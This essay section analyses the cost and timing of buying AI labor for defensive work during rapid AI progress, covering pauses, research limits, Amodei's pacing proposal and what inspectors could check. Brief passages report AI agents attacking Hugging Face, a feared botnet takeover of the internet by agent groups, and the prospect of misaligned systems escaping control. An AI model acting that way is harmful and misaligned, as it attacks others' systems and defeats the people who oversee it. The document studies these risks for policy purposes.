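Waiting makes sense if the extra work the same money will buy later outweighs the value lost to delay. Better algorithms have recently cut the cost of a given task about threefold a year, while H100 rental prices rose at an annual rate of roughly 30 percent between March and October 2026. If both trends continued, $1 million would buy about 2.3 times as much work a year from now. A foundation should therefore wait a year only if each piece of work would still be worth at least 43 percent of what it is worth today. A review of software that hospitals will use for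 ten years might be worth delaying, unless attackers are likely to search the same software within months.

The start of the critical period could be an especially bad time to buy AI labor for defensive work. In the earlier estimate for a year with three years' worth of progress, a defensive task costs 2.5 times as much as usual at the start, the usual amount after a little over three months, and about half the usual amount after six. A defender with a good financial hedge could pay the higher price, but anyone else should try to finish urgent work beforehand.

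Faster progress makes the jump in opportunity cost larger, but the jump doesn't necessarily last longer. If ten years of progress happened in one year and the total elasticity were exactly 1, the opportunity cost would start at ten times its usual level but return to normal in about two and a half months, because the work done per chip-hour would also grow much faster.

AI labor may become cheap too late to help. If the critical period lasts six months, it ends just as AI labor falls to half its usual cost. If people need two months to check and install the resulting patches, the defender has to buy the labor by month four, when it still costs about 80 percent of the usual amount. The saving from waiting may not justify the risk of missing the deadline.

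### Which tasks need an early start

AI labor is only a small part of some defensive work. Suppose a stockpile of protective equipment takes six months to plan and 18 months to manufacture. A foundation that starts today finishes in 24 months. If it waits a year for AI that can do the planning in two weeks, it finishes in about 30 months, even if the planning costs almost nothing. Waiting saves time only if the wait is shorter than the five and a half months AI saves on planning.

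The same comparison gives a rough order for other tasks.

| Task | What takes the time | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines | Factories and biological tests | Now |
| Treaties and public agreement | Persuading people | Now |
| Datasets and evaluation methods | Expert judgment, and records that nobody has kept | Now, so that later AI labor can use them |
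| Finding and fixing software flaws | Human review and installation | As soon as a model can find the flaws |
| Alignment of a new model | Developers have to train the model first | When the model exists, with methods prepared earlier |
| Tools tied to today's models | Mostly AI labor | Later, unless the need is urgent |

Cotra advises specializing now in whatever AI will be worst at when the critical period comes. She expects AI to be better at tasks where success shows quickly. A developer can train a model to write a convincing plan for making a billion masks by having people rate its plans, but training one to manage the thousands of people and robots needed to make the masks is much harder. She therefore considers stockpiles a prime candidate for early work.

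Cotra also thinks it takes years of discussion to build public agreement on an idea like a treaty between the US and China to slow AI progress. Leaders would have to see such a treaty as a real option before they would ask AI to work out the details. Governments could also start removing the red tape that makes it harder for them than for companies to adopt AI. Otherwise, regulators would enter the critical period with much worse tools than the companies they regulate.

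Datasets and evaluation methods are worth preparing early because they make later AI labor more productive. Forethought suggests collecting examples of bad decisions to train AI advisers that help people avoid them. It also suggests saving the working notes and conversations that researchers usually throw away, and recommends building tests for neglected skills such as negotiation, because developers can use the tests to train AI.

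For alignment, such tests could reduce the share of research chips that safety needs, because the agents in Anthropic's August experiment did well on problems with clear scores. People can do much of that preparation now without many chips.

The case for starting early is less clear for deep theoretical problems. Cotra points out that these often need several insights in sequence, so a hundred AIs working in parallel have to wait until one of them finds the next insight. Human researchers who found the first insight before the critical period would save the AIs that step, but they might spend two years on something that AI would later find in a week.

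Forethought's main argument for acting early is that a small speedup can change the order in which technologies arrive. For example, suppose a model that can design a dangerous virus will appear in 13 months, and a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA will be ready in 14. If extra funding gets the screening system ready two months sooner, it will be in place a month before the model instead of a month after. The same two months would matter much less if the screening system were already due well before the model.

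Forethought thinks extra effort might speed up a tool with obvious commercial value by only a few weeks or months, because companies are already building such tools. For neglected tools, the speedup could be many months or even years. These estimates are judgments rather than measurements, but it seems right that a foundation's money does more where nobody else is spending.

Forethought also concedes that some current work can wait and be "done cheaply later." In its appendices, it adds that automation could make early investments trivial to repeat. Earlier translation software, for instance, lost its value when deep learning arrived. Forethought therefore prefers datasets, which many generations of models can use, to software built around one model. It makes an exception for short-lived tools that help at a crucial moment.

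A funder may also worry about acting on a false alarm. Rob Wiblin imagines a foundation that spends $10 billion at the first signs of an intelligence explosion and has nothing to show for it when the explosion doesn't come. Stockpiles, datasets and patched software would still be useful, but a billion dollars' worth of AI analysis might not be, because a later model could redo it for much less. The risk of a false alarm is another reason to start with long-lasting work and postpone large purchases of AI labor until there is a specific need for them.

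### What a limit on research does to the price

A slowdown helps defense by giving slow defensive work more calendar time and by limiting AI research, the largest rival use of chips. The table shows what the developer from the earlier example, with 100 units and research that had become four times as valuable, would do if a law or an agreement limited that research.

| Limit on research | Research | Sales | Defense | Value of the last unit in sales and defense |
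|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 16 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 60 units | 60 | 32 | 8 | 1.25 |
| 40 units | 40 | 48 | 12 | 0.83 |
| Full pause | 0 | 80 | 20 | 0.5 |

Under the limit, the last unit of research may still be worth far more to the developer than the last unit of defense. But the developer can't put any more chips into research, so it now gives up only sales when it does defensive work. With a full pause, the opportunity cost of defense falls to a fifth of its former level.

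However, most of the freed chips go to customers, with sales receiving four units for every one that goes to defense in each row of the table. Cotra mentions that companies may find it more attractive to use AI labor for ordinary goods and services than for defense, and Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve. A company under a research limit could therefore sell access to the freed chips almost at once, and some of the customers would use them for their own AI research.

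Even then, outside defenders would gain, because they would compete with ordinary customers instead of with the developer's own research. Usage limits might also loosen. In the example, the price a foundation pays for a unit of AI labor would fall from 2.5 to 0.5 during a full pause. Work that nobody pays for, such as most alignment research, would still need funding. If the developer, a government or a funder made defense four times as valuable to the developer, a full pause would split the chips evenly between sales and defense.

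If every developer slows down, a limit on research delays the danger as well as the cheap AI labor that research would have produced. Three years' worth of progress improves work per chip-hour by about the same amount whether it takes one year or three, but the slower pace gives defenders three times as many chip-hours along the way, even with no new chips.

The two-period example also shows when a complete ban on research would be worthwhile. With 25 units of compute left before the deadline, the best plan produced 131.25 units of defense. Without research, the developer would need 31.25 units of compute later to match that. A ban is therefore worthwhile if it delays the danger long enough to increase the remaining compute by a quarter. This assumes that the developer uses all its chips for defense, which the table suggests it wouldn't do on its own.

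Cotra treats a pause as a matter of degree and would like the world to take ten or twenty years over a transition that might otherwise take one. She prefers slow, continuous progress to a ten-year pause, because progress might jump when the pause ended. The growing supply of chips could cause a jump by itself. If the world's AI computing power keeps doubling every seven months, it will more than triple during a one-year pause, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended.

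She also thinks it may be worth advancing capabilities a little further before slowing down, especially if developers steer AI toward skills such as biodefense. If people pause too early, their AI can't do much of the defensive work, but if they wait too long, they may no longer control it. And if early systems prove misaligned and don't help, people would have to use the extra time to do the work themselves.

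### Amodei's proposal to pace development

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, takes a similar view of timing. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cyberattacks, but that researchers can learn much from today's models. He believes the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and developers used that time for alignment.

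He gives two reasons for proposing this in September 2026. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second is that the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face alarmed him. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

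His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Companies would still train models, but would take enough time to make each one safe. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists better operations, alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and testing among his intended uses for the extra time.

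At the end of November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined a possible US law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." Some legislators want to go further. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

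Anthropic has also acted on its own. It postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge dataset, from November to January. Unlike the training pauses earlier in the year, this delay wasn't a response to a particular incident. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

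The delay could free a lot of computing power. If the postponed run needed 200 megawatts, the upper estimate for Mythos, six weeks of that capacity would cost roughly $230 million to $350 million at Dylan Patel's prices. That is more than twice the value of the credits Anthropic pledged to Project Glasswing. But the company could use the chips for other research instead. Amodei acknowledges that smaller experiments continue and will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

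Moving staff from capabilities research to safety projects may do more to lower the opportunity cost of defense. If human attention limits how many agents a company can use, moving 100 people leaves fewer to supervise the capabilities agents. An extra chip-hour then adds less to capabilities research and more to the safety projects.

Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei's proposed law might require 60 to 90 days. Such a rule restricts how the new model is used, but the chips can still be used for research with an older model. Suppose the new model does 1.5 times the old model's work per chip-hour. During the wait, a chip-hour can produce either 1.5 units of defense with the new model or one unit of research with the old one, so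 each unit of defense displaces a third less research than usual.

The length of the wait matters because newer models soon replace the best ones. Anthropic released new versions of its top public model in June, September and November 2026. A 14-day wait would cover only a small part of each version's time as the top model, while 60 to 90 days would cover most or all of it. With the longer wait, defenders could use the best model for months before it helped build its successor.

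### If rivals don't slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose its position without delaying the danger much. If the leading companies are as close as Cotra thinks, a six-week delay could be longer than Anthropic's whole lead. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial." If AI were making three years' progress in one, six weeks would equal about four months of ordinary progress.

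If one company slows down alone, the opportunity cost of defense changes only at that company. Its rivals have as much reason as before to put chips into research, and perhaps more if they see a chance to take the lead. If the company rented out its spare chips, a rival could use them for research too. For that reason Amodei wants a law that applies to everyone, with voluntary standards in the meantime.

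Amodei's competitors have said they agree with him, but they don't all mean the same thing. Sam Altman accepted the need to control the pace of frontier AI development, and on the day Amodei's second essay came out, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI could become. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay but thought research was unlikely to slow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public instead.

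For defenders outside the companies, Musk's version could be worse than no slowdown. Developers would keep using their chips for capabilities research, so the opportunity cost of defense would stay high, and outsiders would lose access to the best models. This version would help mainly against people who might misuse a public model.

OpenAI's proposed limit on model capability could be much better for defense if companies kept to it. A company that had reached the limit couldn't use more research to build a smarter model, but it could still make existing models run on less compute. Defensive work would face less competition for chips, while the work done per chip-hour kept growing. However, the limit would have to take effect before the danger arrived, and a limit set well above human ability might take effect too late.

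Governments may be harder to persuade than companies. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins." He also quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut China out of global governance. The United States and China have since set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes, but it doesn't limit research in either country.

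Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the US and its allies, which leaves less time than he hopes for. Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind, which is Steve Newman's estimate for the best open-weight models. If US developers halved their pace and Chinese developers kept theirs, China would catch up in 16 months, and the slowdown would have delayed frontier models by only eight months. An extra year or two would use up more than the whole lead, unless China slowed down too. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which could slow its developers without an agreement.

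### What inspectors could check

A limit on capabilities research is as hard to define as a legal minimum for safety research, and a company would gain by labeling as much research as possible as safety work. If a company under the 40-unit limit relabeled another 20 units of capabilities research as safety work, its accounts would show 60 units for sales and defense, but only 40 would actually go to them. The opportunity cost of real defensive work would rise from 0.83 back to 1.25.

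Rules about events are easier to enforce than rules about purposes. An inspector can find out when a large training run started, or whether a company used a new model for research during a waiting period, without deciding what counts as safety. But a company can obey such rules and still do a lot of capabilities research on a smaller scale. If small experiments predict the results of large ones well, a ban on large runs would free few chips for defense, since researchers would still have plenty of valuable small experiments to run.

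Inspectors also need access. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports embedded evaluators but says companies have not given them all the access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that anyone can write requirements for a risk report that a reluctant company couldn't game. An evaluator who saw only finished reports would have trouble spotting the 20 relabeled units, but would have a much better chance with access to the record of jobs on the company's chips and to the people who submitted them.
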